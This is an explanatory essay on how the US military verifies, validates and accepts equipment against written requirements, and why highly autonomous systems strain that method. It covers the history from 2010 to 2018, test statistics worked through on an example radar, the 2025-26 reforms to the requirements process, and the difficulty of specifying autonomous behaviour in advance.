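# Requirements-based verification and validation of military systems, and what highly autonomous systems need instead

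## Verification, validation and behaviour that is not fixed in advance

Requirements-based verification and validation is how armed forces usually decide whether new equipment is fit to buy. Officials write down what the equipment must do, how well and under what conditions. A contractor builds to that list, testers check the product against it, and a senior official accepts or rejects the product largely on their results. The method suits equipment whose designers settle its behaviour before delivery, such as a rifle, a truck or a radio. Since about 2010, defence scientists and testers, most of them American, have argued that the method cannot give enough confidence in systems that choose their own actions in situations nobody listed. Examples include an unmanned submarine that replans its route and a drone that picks out vehicles by itself. Their argument depends on a few terms that people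 often confuse in everyday speech.

### The basic terms

A *requirement* is a statement, agreed before development or purchase, of what a system must do, how well and under what conditions. An army that wants a new hand torch might require a beam of 200 lumens, six hours of light from one battery at 20 °C, survival of a one-metre drop onto concrete, and a weight under 300 grams.

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means showing that it does what its users need in its intended use, whatever the requirements say. A torch, for example, can pass verification but fail validation. An engineer measures its beam, runs down its battery, drops it and weighs it, and it meets every requirement. But when a platoon takes it on a winter night patrol, the soldiers cannot work the small recessed switch in gloves, the cold halves the battery life, and the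 white beam gives away their position.

The engineer's bench work is a small example of *developmental testing*, which is done during development and mainly checks a system against technical requirements. The patrol is a small example of *operational testing*, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. *Acceptance* is the official decision that the army may buy the torch in quantity or issue it, together with the evidence behind that decision. If the army accepted the torch on the bench results alone, it would own several thousand torches that its soldiers would not use.

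The US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) distinguishes verification from validation in much the same way. In the glossary of its *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), verification answers "Did you build the system correctly?" and validation answers "Is it the right solution to the problem?" The glossary ties validation to the performance requirements of "stakeholders", judged under operationally realistic conditions, so even official validation depends partly on written expectations.

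The torch's requirements left out gloves, cold and the enemy, but three more lines would fix that. Until the army writes them, soldiers can tape over half the lens and carry spare batteries in an inside pocket. When equipment chooses its own actions, it is harder to add the missing requirements and harder for users to improvise.

### Automation and autonomy

A working group of researchers and testers from the army, navy and air force laboratories and other defence bodies produced the 2015 strategy. They used *automation* to mean that a system runs with little or no operator involvement but performs only the actions its designers gave it, typically predetermined responses to well-defined tasks. They used *autonomy* to mean that a system has "intelligence-based capabilities" that let it respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. An autopilot that holds an aircraft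 at 3,000 metres is an example of automation, while an unmanned aircraft that loses its engine over unfamiliar country and picks a field to land in is closer to autonomy.

The boundary between automation and autonomy is not sharp, and the group conceded that it was still debated. A programmer who writes "stay fifty metres from any obstacle" has predetermined the response, yet her rule also covers obstacles she never imagined. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, observed that many machines fall along a spectrum, and that writers often reserve the word "autonomous" for machines with some ability to teach themselves. The 2015 definition has no such condition. Nor does the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers systems that run on complex hand-written rules as well as those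 that use machine learning. The distinction is useful to a tester because automation comes with a list of intended responses that she can check one by one, whereas with autonomy, on the 2015 definition, part of that list is missing.

### Frozen, revised and learning software

"Not fixed in advance" can mean at least three things, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

Even when a system's software is fixed, the situations it meets can change. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, mention image-analysis systems that had "learned" to tell US from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. On a reconnaissance drone, such a classifier would mislabel vehicles when the lighting did not match the pattern in its training pictures, even if its software was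 exactly what the testers had examined.

People may also revise the software between missions. If an enemy repaints its vehicles and sets out decoys, engineers might retrain the drone's classifier overnight and load the new version before the morning flight. The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, which the Department of Defense excerpts in its 2025 guidebook, calls for tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and for further verification and testing of changes made after the first operational tests. In principle, someone can test each version before it changes again. In practice, there may not be time, and it may be unclear how much of the old evidence applies to the new version.

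The software may also learn in use. A jammer on an aircraft, for example, might adjust its signals to an unfamiliar radar and keep the adjustment for the next sortie, with no engineer involved. Haugh and colleagues noted that testers have traditionally judged a system as it is today. For a system like the jammer, testers would have to predict its effectiveness "as it might become".

The case against requirements-based acceptance is strongest for the jammer, because by the third sortie it is no longer the system that passed the test. Its owners can avoid this by switching off the learning and treating the result as frozen software. For the retrained drone, the objection is mostly about time and cost. For the frozen drone, it depends on the number and variety of situations, which are also a difficulty for large conventional programs. Evidence about systems that learn in use therefore proves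 little about a drone that does not.

Nondeterminism is a separate property that writers often confuse with learning. The 2015 strategy uses the US National Research Council's definition, under which a nondeterministic system will not always respond identically to identical inputs, whether or not it adapts. Sensor noise can be enough to cause this. A frozen neural network can be fully deterministic and still behave unexpectedly. Testers can settle a case with one passed test if the program is deterministic, but a passed test of a nondeterministic program gives them only one sample from a distribution of possible results.

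### The argument in outline

Nobody's version is quite the same, but the parts fit together as follows:

1. Acceptance rests on requirements that officials wrote beforehand.
2. Nobody can write down in full, as requirements, what counts as correct behaviour for an autonomous system.
3. Where the software's behaviour comes from training on data, engineers cannot trace that behaviour back to particular requirements.
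4. Tests cannot cover the situations that the system will meet.
5. The system changes after acceptance, so the evidence describes an earlier system.
6. Therefore evidence that a system meets its requirements does not by itself justify fielding it.

Premises 2 to 5 are independent reasons for doubt. An army could write perfect requirements and still face too many situations to test, or test thoroughly and then have a software update invalidate the results. This independence makes the argument hard to refute with a single reply, but not every premise applies to every system. Premise 3 does not apply to a drone with frozen, hand-written code, and premise 5 does not apply to its software. Premise 1 is open to a different objection, because operational testing exists to catch equipment like the torch, which passes on the bench but fails in use.

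Requirements for crewed equipment were never complete, but people filled the gaps. The Department of Defense's working group pointed out in 2015 that certification often assumes a human operator can compensate for brittleness, which is software's inability to cope with errors or new situations. Haugh and colleagues made the same point about safety, noting that testers have relied on operators' training and common sense, in the field and on the test range. If there is no operator, or the operator has only an intermittent radio link, a gap in the requirements that used to be harmless may become dangerous.

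The words "by itself" in the conclusion matter because the argument could mean either that armed forces should give up requirements as the basis of acceptance, or that they should keep requirements and add other kinds of evidence. The 2015 working group took the second, weaker reading. The first of its five goals was to write better requirements, in mathematical form where possible, with software tools to check whether each one is testable and to trace it through the design.

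### Who made the argument, 2010 to 2018

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) is an early and influential statement of the problem. Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, wrote it after a nine-month study of where the Air Force should spend its research money. He ranked autonomy among the most valuable investments available, largely because it could save manpower, and he saw certification as the obstacle. He wrote that a highly adaptive system could face so many possible input states that testers could examine only an insignificant fraction of them. Such systems were therefore "inherently unverifiable by today's methods", and nobody could certify them for any but comparatively trivial uses. He thought a solution might take a decade or more, and he worried that adversaries would gain an advantage by skipping certification. According to a notice in the report,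 these were the chief scientist's conclusions and not necessarily Air Force policy.

This is almost entirely premise 4. Dahm's executive summary gives no estimate of the number of states, and it has little to do with how people write requirements.

Testers were raising the subject themselves by March 2012, when Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012) presented *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation* at an industry conference on testing. They began with the demand for unmanned systems, citing a Department of Defense roadmap that listed 138 of them.

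Four months later, the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board went beyond counting states and criticised the form of the test. Traditional testers repeat a test, measure the response and compare it with a documented specification. An autonomous system makes "non-scripted, but bounded, decisions" and may reach its goal in a way that nobody specified, so the board wanted tests that judge whether the system achieves the mission and let it choose how. On test ranges, safety staff confined an unmanned system to an area that they had worked out from its scripted path. When a system left the script, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination equipment damaged or destroyed the vehicle. A drone that found a better path, as its designers intended, would have seemed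 to them to be out of control.

The Defense Science Board also reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. Forces at war needed the equipment immediately, so they took prototypes. Troops then used them in ways that neither the requirements process nor the engineers had anticipated. The prominent example was the arming of the Predator, a reconnaissance drone. This history is good evidence that requirements may not cover how a system is eventually used, but it does little to show that requirements-based acceptance fails for autonomous systems, because the services had bypassed that process and many of these machines were remotely operated, with little autonomy to test.

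The research effort that followed arose from both the 2012 board report and an earlier memorandum. The memorandum, issued by the Secretary of Defense in April 2011, made autonomy one of seven priorities for science and technology. In testimony to the House of Representatives, the U.S. Air Force (2015) cited the board report's call for coordinated research across the services in four areas, including test, evaluation, validation and verification. The working group for that area became fully active in 2014 and published its strategy in May 2015.

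The strategy is a plan for research spending that lists four challenges, six gaps and five goals. It contains no experiment. The group observed that requirements are the primary basis for verification at each milestone of a purchase, but that the existing requirements for autonomous systems were not written to be verifiable. It also observed that engineers lacked ways to trace the behaviour of learning systems to requirements, and that nobody could test such systems under all known conditions. The group looked to three remedies: evidence that accumulates through development, monitors that constrain a system while it runs, and structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

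Exhaustive testing is impractical even for ordinary software. A program with just two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take some 585,000 years. The Department of Defense's group contradicted itself on this point. Early in the strategy, it described testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs as the standard practice, which autonomy would put out of reach. Later, in defence of run-time monitors, it called the idea that anybody tests current software exhaustively a "misguided assumption", and explained that confidence in safety-critical software comes from quality steps, checklists and verification practices. The later passage is right, so the lack of exhaustive testing cannot be what sets autonomous systems apart. The difference has to lie in how safely engineers can reason from tested cases to untested ones.

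The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in its 2016 Summer Study on Autonomy. According to Llorens, in *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, the board concluded that autonomy offered substantial operational benefits alongside potential perils. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reports that the board expected scepticism and resistance towards autonomous weapons. On testing, Firlej and Taeihagh quote the board's finding that conventional capabilities were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". They take this to be about systems that absorb data in real time. On that reading, the claim is much narrower than Dahm's, because it covers the jammer but not the frozen drone.

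By 2018, Haugh and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Department of Defense, had separated the problems more clearly. In a survey prepared for a technical meeting between the United States and the United Kingdom, they listed ten recurring challenges from training materials that the department was then developing. One was that specifications of autonomous behaviour tend to be incomplete because their writers work by analogy with human behaviour. They listed changes after fielding separately from the checking of training data. They wrote that in machine learning the relation between input and output is opaque and "there is no procedural logic to be traced".

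Haugh and colleagues also gave a reason why Dahm's count of states matters. Many defence uses can tolerate a catastrophic failure only at a very low probability. They held that traditional statistical test designs cannot show that such failures are rare enough when the space of possible states is extremely large and highly nonlinear, so that a small change in the input can produce a large change in behaviour. Their argument is about inference from a sample, so it applies to frozen software as much as to software that learns.

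## How requirements written before procurement decide acceptance

The argument's first premise is that acceptance rests on requirements that officials wrote beforehand. It is the easiest premise to check, because the US Department of Defense publishes most of its rules. This section applies those rules to a fictional conventional system, a truck-mounted radar that warns an air base of low-flying cruise missiles. The radar follows the steps of "major capability acquisition", the department's route for large programmes. The department has five other routes, including one for software and one for urgent needs, and their steps differ.

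### From a military need to a contract

Before anyone proposes a radar, planners find that the defenders of the base get forty seconds' warning of a missile flying at 250 metres a second, and that they need two minutes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* outlines the older sequence, in which a study like this one, called a capabilities-based assessment, normally leads to an initial capabilities document. Once the responsible authority has approved that document, analysts compare the alternatives, which here might include a sensor on a balloon or more radars of a type the service already owns. Until somebody chooses one, the requirement is little more than "two minutes' warning", and the service can rewrite it cheaply.

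If the service chooses a new radar, it writes a more detailed capability document. The document's *key performance parameters* are the few measures the service treats as essential. Each has a *threshold*, the lowest acceptable value, and an *objective*, a better value the service would like to have. A small cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in two minutes, so one parameter might be the probability of detecting it at that range, with a threshold of 0.90 and an objective of 0.95.

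Until 2025, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of the services' vice chiefs, had authority over such numbers in programmes of joint interest. According to AcqNotes' *JCIDS Overview*, an unofficial guide, the council validated each parameter together with its threshold and objective. "Validated" here means that the council had approved the requirement, not that anyone had tested the equipment. In principle, a service that wanted to settle for 0.85 had to go back to the council.

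Engineers then translate the parameter into a technical specification covering transmitter power, antenna size, receiver noise and false alarm rate. The specification becomes part of the contract. The programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, can agree changes to it with the contractor, usually for a price, as long as the radar still meets the parameters.

Engineers often draw the process as a V, and the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) includes the standard version. Engineers work down the left side, turning early studies into a concept of operations and then into a detailed design. They then work up the right side, verifying the integrated system and then validating it. They write the verification and validation plans on the way down, so much of what will count as success is settled before there is a system to test.

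The most detailed of these plans is the *verification matrix*, a table with a row for every requirement and a column for the method of checking it. Engineers conventionally use four methods:

| Requirement for the radar | Method | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Has the standard military power connector | Inspection | An inspector looks at the connector and reads the part number |
| Survives 20 years of road vibration | Analysis | Engineers calculate metal fatigue from a shorter trial |
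| Three soldiers can set it up in 20 minutes | Demonstration | Three soldiers set it up while an observer times them |
| Detects the target at 30 km with probability at least 0.90 | Test | A target flies measured approaches while instruments record the results |

The choice of verification method can matter as much as the required value. If the programme manager changes the last row from "test" to "analysis" because target flights are expensive, the requirement is still 0.90, but the evidence for meeting it is now a calculation. Engineers must also be able to connect each requirement in the matrix to some part of the design, which is harder with learned components.

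### From a test plan to a decision

The programme manager also sets up a team of testers and other specialists to write the test master plan. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), this plan records what the programme manager and the testers have agreed to test, and why. It ties each decision in the programme to the technical requirements and operational measures that the system must meet before going further. The team cannot change the 0.90, but it can decide what counts as a detection, and a generous definition can make the requirement easier to meet, just as a lower number would.

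Testers have some influence over requirements because the Department of Defense wants test planning to begin in parallel with planning for the purchase. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) lists helping officials write "measurable and testable" requirements as one purpose of starting this early. A tester could then object to a requirement such as "the radar shall give adequate warning" before it reached a contract.

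Next, in developmental testing, the contractor and then the government test the radar against its specification. If it detects only 85% of targets, the programme manager can pay for a repair, ask the owner of the requirement to relax it, or continue and hope that a later version does better. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023), by two senior test officials, reports that programmes rarely set aside the time and money to fix serious problems found just before fielding, so they often cut functions or performance to stay on schedule.

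In operational testing, ordinary soldiers run the radar in the field. Under US law, the purpose of this stage is to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat. *Effectiveness* means that a unit with the radar can accomplish its mission. *Suitability* covers reliability, maintenance, training and whether the crew can handle the workload. The Department of Defense's instruction requires a radar representative of the production model, tested in conditions that include the relevant extremes of weather and the threats it is likely to meet during its life, such as jamming and cyberattack.

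The people who run this test cannot change a requirement or decide whether the service buys the radar. For programmes on a special oversight list, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on the results independently of the programme manager. The senior official responsible for the programme, the milestone decision authority, then considers those reports alongside cost and schedule. A report that the radar is ineffective is embarrassing, but the official can still approve production, approve a small batch, or send the radar back for more work.

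This discretion is reasonable because the same shortfall can matter more in one place than in another. Moyer's undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* (2010), uses the standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a failure by its consequence. A radar that misses one missile in eight may be tolerable at a base with three other sensors, while a radar that misses one in ten may be unacceptable at a base with no others.

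### Sixteen successes in sixteen trials

Suppose the test plan calls for the detection requirement to be "shown with 80% confidence". The testers fly a target towards the radar several times and count the detections. They can pass the radar after 16 trials if it detects the target in every one.

To see why, let *p* be the radar's true probability of detecting the target. If the trials are independent, the chance of 16 detections in a row is *p*¹⁶. For a radar exactly at the threshold, this is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.185, and for any worse radar it is lower. Requiring 16 detections in 16 trials will therefore pass an inadequate radar less than about 18.5% of the time, which is within the 20% chance of error that 80% confidence allows. Fifteen trials would not be enough, since 0.9¹⁵ is about 0.206.

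The 80% is how often the rule would catch a bad radar, not the probability that this radar is good, although people often read it that way. To get that probability, the testers would have to state what they believed before the first flight and then update that belief with Bayes' theorem. Moyer illustrates this with a drone engine whose specification calls for an average of 100 hours between failures. Its designers expect 103 hours and are 95% sure that the figure lies between 98 and 108. Test results then move the estimate and narrow the range. For the radar, someone who started out treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end up 83% sure that it met the threshold, while someone who had seen the same contractor's last radar fail might end up much less sure. The Department of Defense encourages testers to use Bayesian or similar methods when combining results from successive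 tests.

The rule would also fail a good radar more often than it passed one. A radar that achieves the objective of 0.95 has only a 44% chance of detecting all 16 targets. If the testers instead flew 29 trials and allowed one miss, that chance of passing would rise to 57%, while an inadequate radar would still pass less than 20% of the time. The 13 extra flights would mainly reduce the contractor's risk of having a good radar rejected, with almost no change in the army's risk of accepting a bad one.

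None of this arithmetic refers to missiles or antennas, and it is only as good as four assumptions about the trials.

Testers must define success before the test, because the calculation means little if they decide after seeing the result. For example, they must decide whether it counts as a detection if the radar shows a faint mark at 30 kilometres, loses it, and finds it again at 24.

The trial conditions must also be stated, because the result applies only to similar conditions. After 16 approaches over flat desert in dry air, an engineer may have good physical reasons to extend the result to light rain, but those reasons come from her knowledge of radar, not from the trials.

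Comparable trials are hard to arrange. Multiplying 0.9 by itself 16 times gives the right probability only if each flight is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the testers fly all sixteen on one afternoon, with one target on one course, favourable atmospheric conditions could help every flight. In the extreme case, all the flights succeed or fail together, so they amount to a single trial, and a radar at the threshold has a 90% chance of a perfect score.

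Finally, the radar must stay the same. If the contractor loads new signal-processing software after the tenth flight, the testers have ten trials of one radar and six of another, unless they can argue that the change did not affect detection. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, testers who combine data from different tests must check whether later hardware or software changes have affected results they had already approved for use. Letting the contractor start again after each failed series causes a related problem. A radar exactly at the threshold has about a 46% chance of a perfect sixteen within three attempts, even if the contractor doesn't improve it.

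For most radars, testers can meet these assumptions well enough. They understand how rain and terrain affect a radio beam, and they can freeze the software for a month. Requirements about rare failures take many more trials to test, but that is a problem for conventional equipment too.

### What written requirements are good for

Agreeing on a number in advance serves several purposes that are hard to serve otherwise. This process is still easy to ridicule, and people who want faster purchases often do.

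Written requirements most obviously affect the contract. If the specification calls for 0.90 at 30 kilometres and the radar achieves 0.80, the government has grounds to withhold payment or demand a repair. If the contract asks only for a radar that "supports the defence of the base", the two sides will end up in a legal dispute over whether the radar complies. A contractor can also put a price on meeting a specific figure, but would have to guess the cost of meeting whatever standard a general later applies.

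Competing companies also benefit because they can all bid against the same list of requirements. A losing company can check whether the winner met the threshold. An official who preferred the winner for other reasons would have to explain why she ignored the threshold.

The documents also record who was responsible for these decisions. Years later, for example after a missile gets through, an investigator can find out who set the threshold, who agreed to lower it, and who approved production despite a poor test report.

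Test results can also protect a programme politically. Moyer compared two US Army projects of the 1970s and 1980s that attracted heavy criticism, the M-1 Abrams tank and an anti-aircraft gun called DIVAD. The tank had a rigorous test plan that its managers adapted as they found faults, and it survived. The gun's managers had deliberately kept testing short, and the programme was cancelled, even though some people in the Army and Congress thought it was the right weapon at the right time. Moyer argues that this happened because its managers lacked the data to defend it. He acknowledges other major differences between the programmes, and two cases cannot prove the point, but his account fits how officials use test evidence, which they need to persuade Congress as well as to find faults.

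### Operational testing as a reply

The best reply to the first premise is that the US system already has a stage for judging equipment by its usefulness, regardless of its specification. The Defense Science Board's 2024 report explicitly matches developmental testing to verification and operational testing to validation.

The radar could pass the first and fail the second, as the torch did. Suppose it passes all 16 detection trials and meets every other requirement in the matrix. At the air base, the crew finds that lorries on a nearby motorway set off an alarm every few minutes. The false alarms are within the specified rate, because the specification's author had a quieter site in mind. By the second night the crew has turned down the sensitivity, and when a target missile arrives unannounced, the operators see it with thirty seconds to spare. An operational tester can report that the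 radar is ineffective even though the contractor has met every requirement.

Real programmes run into this kind of trouble. In *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, the two officials wrote that programmes put off testing in realistic missions until late in development, and so are late to discover faults that affect performance in those missions. Their account shows that experienced testers consider the pattern familiar, but not how common it is, because they named no systems and gave no count.

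The Predator, a reconnaissance drone that troops later armed, is a documented case of the opposite mismatch. By 2010, Moyer could analyse two separate missions for it, surveillance and the destruction of high-value targets. Even a careful test against the original reconnaissance needs would have been a poor guide to the aircraft's eventual military value, because those needs did not include striking targets. An official who relied on compliance alone could have rejected a useful aircraft, or accepted it without learning anything about its value for strikes.

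These cases weaken the first premise if it means that officials look only at requirements, since in the US system, at least, they look at more than that. But operational testing is less independent of advance planning than the reply suggests. Testers take their scenarios from the concept of operations and official lists of mission tasks, and the measures of effectiveness in the Department of Defense's manual for test plans include technical measures derived from operational requirements. If the concept of operations omits the motorway, the operational test may omit it too. The testers in the example found the problem because they went to a real base with a real crew, and it could be seen there on an ordinary night.

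Soldiers also don't try a production-representative radar until after years of design work, when a basic change is expensive. This was the main complaint in the 2023 article, which proposed judging mission performance continuously from the earliest design. The two officials expected that requirements would probably change from separate performance parameters to "system behaviors" described in a computer model. This may suit autonomous systems better than a list of numbers, but somebody would still have to decide which behaviours are acceptable and put them in the model.

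The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about timing in 2024, in a study of testing and its oversight that Congress had requested. It found that the services learn much of what they know about a system's performance after testing has officially finished. It therefore recommended linking operational testing more closely with training, and moving towards continuous development, testing and assessment of adversaries' capabilities. In practice, an air base that noticed the motorway problem during an exercise would report it to the engineers as test evidence, even if the radar had been in service for two years.

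The board credited structured systems engineering, of which testing is an essential part, with producing military systems that people could use with sufficient confidence in complex environments. It argued for change because adversaries were improving quickly and because software-intensive weapons, new technologies and combinations of systems were straining a process built around single purchases. It examined artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons and directed energy, and concluded that test methods must mature alongside all three technologies. It did not say that the existing method had failed, or that requirements-based acceptance cannot work.

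Operational testing only partly answers the objection for autonomous systems, because operational testers also have to infer from the situations they have seen how a system will behave in those they have not. Physics and long experience help them do this for the radar, but a second stage of testing does not by itself give them comparable help with a system that chooses its own actions.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

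From 2003, the US approved military requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which the services sent capability documents to the Joint Staff and the oversight council for validation. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, issued a memorandum to end JCIDS, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* describes the change as returning requirements to the services after 22 years.

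The public text of the order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), carries a later date of 7 November. In it, Hegseth and Feinberg told the council to stop validating the services' own requirement documents as far as the law permits. Each service now decides on its own requirements, a narrower change than the abolition of requirements that the headline could suggest. A document counts as a "joint performance requirement" only if the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signs a memorandum that gives the legal basis and explains why it is necessary. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to deal with it.

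The council's job is now to rank the joint force's most important operational problems each year, which might include defending air bases against cruise missiles. A new board uses the ranking to recommend where money should go, and can draw on a reserve fund that begins with the 2027 budget. A separate new body works with industry on the top-ranked problems and runs experiments, partly to refine the requirements.

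The replacement took effect on 15 January 2026, according to MHSRS's briefing slides on the new procedure, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* (2026). Bertuca (2026), in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, reported on 30 January that the Pentagon had formally implemented a detailed framework that gave the services more authority and tied requirements more closely to funding. According to the slides, the services may use their own document formats, and the Joint Staff reviews their requirements for matters such as duplication and whether systems can work together. Regional and other combatant commands can also write a requirement without a service sponsor, by stating the task, the conditions and the standard. The radar's requirement has nearly the same form, since the radar must detect a missile (the task) at 30 kilometres (the condition) with a probability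 of at least 0.90 (the standard).

Requirements therefore still normally come before purchase, and the main change is who approves them. If the Air Force wanted to lower the radar's threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, it would no longer have to persuade the vice chiefs of the other services, unless the threshold was a joint requirement. The Office of the Secretary of War also told the services to review their own procedures and give procurement staff more freedom to trade performance for speed, cost or newer technology. Lowering the threshold in such a trade would also make the test easier. At 0.85, ten successes in ten trials are enough for 80% confidence, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.197.

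The order directs the services to remove reviews and certifications that add little value, but it contains no instructions on how to conduct developmental or operational testing. Its effect will depend largely on which reviews and certifications the services remove. One service official told Breaking Defense that the department could now go a lot faster, but the big question was whether it was moving "in the right direction".

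A less conspicuous instruction, that the services make room for "buy-before-build or experimentation-led approaches", may matter more for the sequence of events. The order does not define these terms, but the first presumably means buying an existing product rather than developing a new one, and the second means trying products before deciding what to require. Under either approach, the radar may exist before the requirement does. This could have prevented the trouble with the motorway, because soldiers would have tried a radar at the base before anyone fixed the permitted rate of false alarms. But a service that has tried one company's radar and liked it may set the threshold at 0.87 because that is what the radar can achieve, whether or not 0.87 is enough to protect the base.

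## Can correct behaviour be written down in advance?

The argument's second premise is that nobody can write a complete set of requirements for an autonomous system's correct behaviour. Some people who say this mean that officials currently write requirements badly, in which case better methods and training would help. Others mean that even skilled writers cannot produce complete, testable requirements before the system exists.

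The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems gives some support to both claims. In theory, requirements should be enough for an outside company to design an acceptable system and for testers to check it. The department considers writing such requirements manageable for hardware, power supplies and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour, mainly because when officials write the requirements, nobody knows the details of the situations the system will meet.

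Researchers on civilian systems have the same complaint. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements "a significant bottleneck for verification". It suggested that autonomous systems should presumably be "robust in conditions of environmental uncertainty". Few people would disagree with that requirement, but a tester could not use it to decide whether a particular robot had passed.

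### The robot arm

The guidebook's main example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. A team of systems engineers tries to write this behaviour down and fails in one of two ways.

Requirements writers may specify too much. Suppose they begin with "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". No arm can meet both requirements, because the tool is an object. They then replace "objects" with a list of things to avoid, but the list cannot include everything that might enter the workspace. An arm that knocks over an unlisted coffee cup still meets the requirement. If they also specify the path, speed and angle of approach, they have designed the behaviour themselves and left nothing for the autonomy specialist to do.

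Requirements writers may instead specify too little. A reviewer strikes out each detailed requirement as "untestable" or "not specific enough", until all that remains is something like "the arm shall retrieve tools safely". The designer and the tester must then each guess what "safely" means, and if their guesses differ, the contract does not settle who is right.

The department attributes these mistakes to engineers who lack expertise in autonomy, so the example mostly supports the milder claim that officials write requirements badly. A specialist might require the arm to grasp the tool within 30 seconds in at least 95% of trials, with ten other objects from a stated collection placed randomly around it. The specialist might also require that the arm press on any of those objects with more than five newtons in no more than 1% of trials. This specification contains no contradiction, lets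 the designer choose the arm's path, and can be tested in much the same way as the radar's 0.90.

The specialist's requirement can now be verified, but it may not describe what the users need. That depends on whether she chose the right collection of objects and whether five newtons is the right figure. Five newtons will not hurt a steel pipe, though it might set off a damaged fuse. An arm that passes on a workshop bench may be useless in the flooded engine room of a ship.

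The department also points out that the same behaviour is often desirable in some circumstances and undesirable in others. Complete requirements would therefore have to specify the circumstances in which each available action is correct. If the right action depended on just 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tool is hot or whether a person is within reach, a full table would have 2²⁰ rows, or a little over a million. Engineers instead write general rules that each cover thousands of rows, and problems arise in the rows where a sensible rule leads to a bad action.

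### The operator as an unwritten requirement

Specifications for crewed equipment have the same gaps, but the crew fills them. A captain ordered to survey a channel for mines and return by dawn knows without being told that she should stop for a man in the water, go round a fishing fleet, and come home early if the engine catches fire. None of this is in the ship's specification. The navy relies on her judgement, which it checks through selection, training and examinations, separately from the verification matrix it uses for the ship.

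The department gives this as a reason why requirements for autonomous systems are so often incomplete. People who write a concept of operations leave many assumptions unstated because they can rely on human readers to infer them. If the survey vessel has no captain, each of these assumptions becomes a missing requirement, and the designer has no earlier document to copy it from. Interviews with captains would recover some of the assumptions, but people are not good at listing what they take for granted.

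Sparrow, Tate and colleagues concluded in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018) that once a machine takes over a crew's task, testers have to look explicitly for the failures the crew used to prevent, possibly with new methods and equipment.

Keeping an operator on a radio link does not remove the problem. Many designs assume a person will step in to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check this assumption effectively, according to *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference session by defence researchers from several countries. In the paper's example, software that is right 95% of the time but hard for its operator to correct may do worse in practice than software that is right 90% of the time with a better-designed human role.

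In an invented example, if the operator of the 95% system catches one error in ten and the operator of the 90% system catches seven in ten, the first system and its operator are together right 95.5% of the time, and the second pair 97%. A requirement that covers only the software would therefore favour the worse pair. Operators can also overrule a machine that is right, as Helmer and colleagues noted. If the first operator wrongly overrules 3% of the correct decisions, the first pair's accuracy falls below 93%.

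### From keeping a distance to obeying the law

How fully correct behaviour can be written down in advance depends on the behaviour. A useful check is whether a tester watching the system could mark the result right or wrong.

Suppose first that an unmanned submarine must stay at least 50 metres from obstacles. The tester can record the distance to every obstacle during the run and fail the submarine if any distance drops below 50 metres. She needs a definition of "obstacle" that settles whether a shoal of fish counts. She also needs an exception for narrow places, since a submarine in the middle of a channel 80 metres wide is only 40 metres from each side. Finally, she needs a second requirement that the submarine travel, because one that never leaves harbour could meet the first.

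Sensors also involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed targets that better wording cannot remove. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. If engineers raise its detection threshold, slow-moving objects cause fewer false alarms, but the radar misses more real targets. Similarly, a more cautious self-driving car may brake for more paper bags. The requirement must therefore state how many obstacles the submarine may miss and how often it may swerve for nothing, and there may be no available sensor that meets both limits. Writing such a requirement is laborious, but engineers can do it before the submarine exists, so the claim that nobody can write adequate requirements in advance is wrong for this behaviour.

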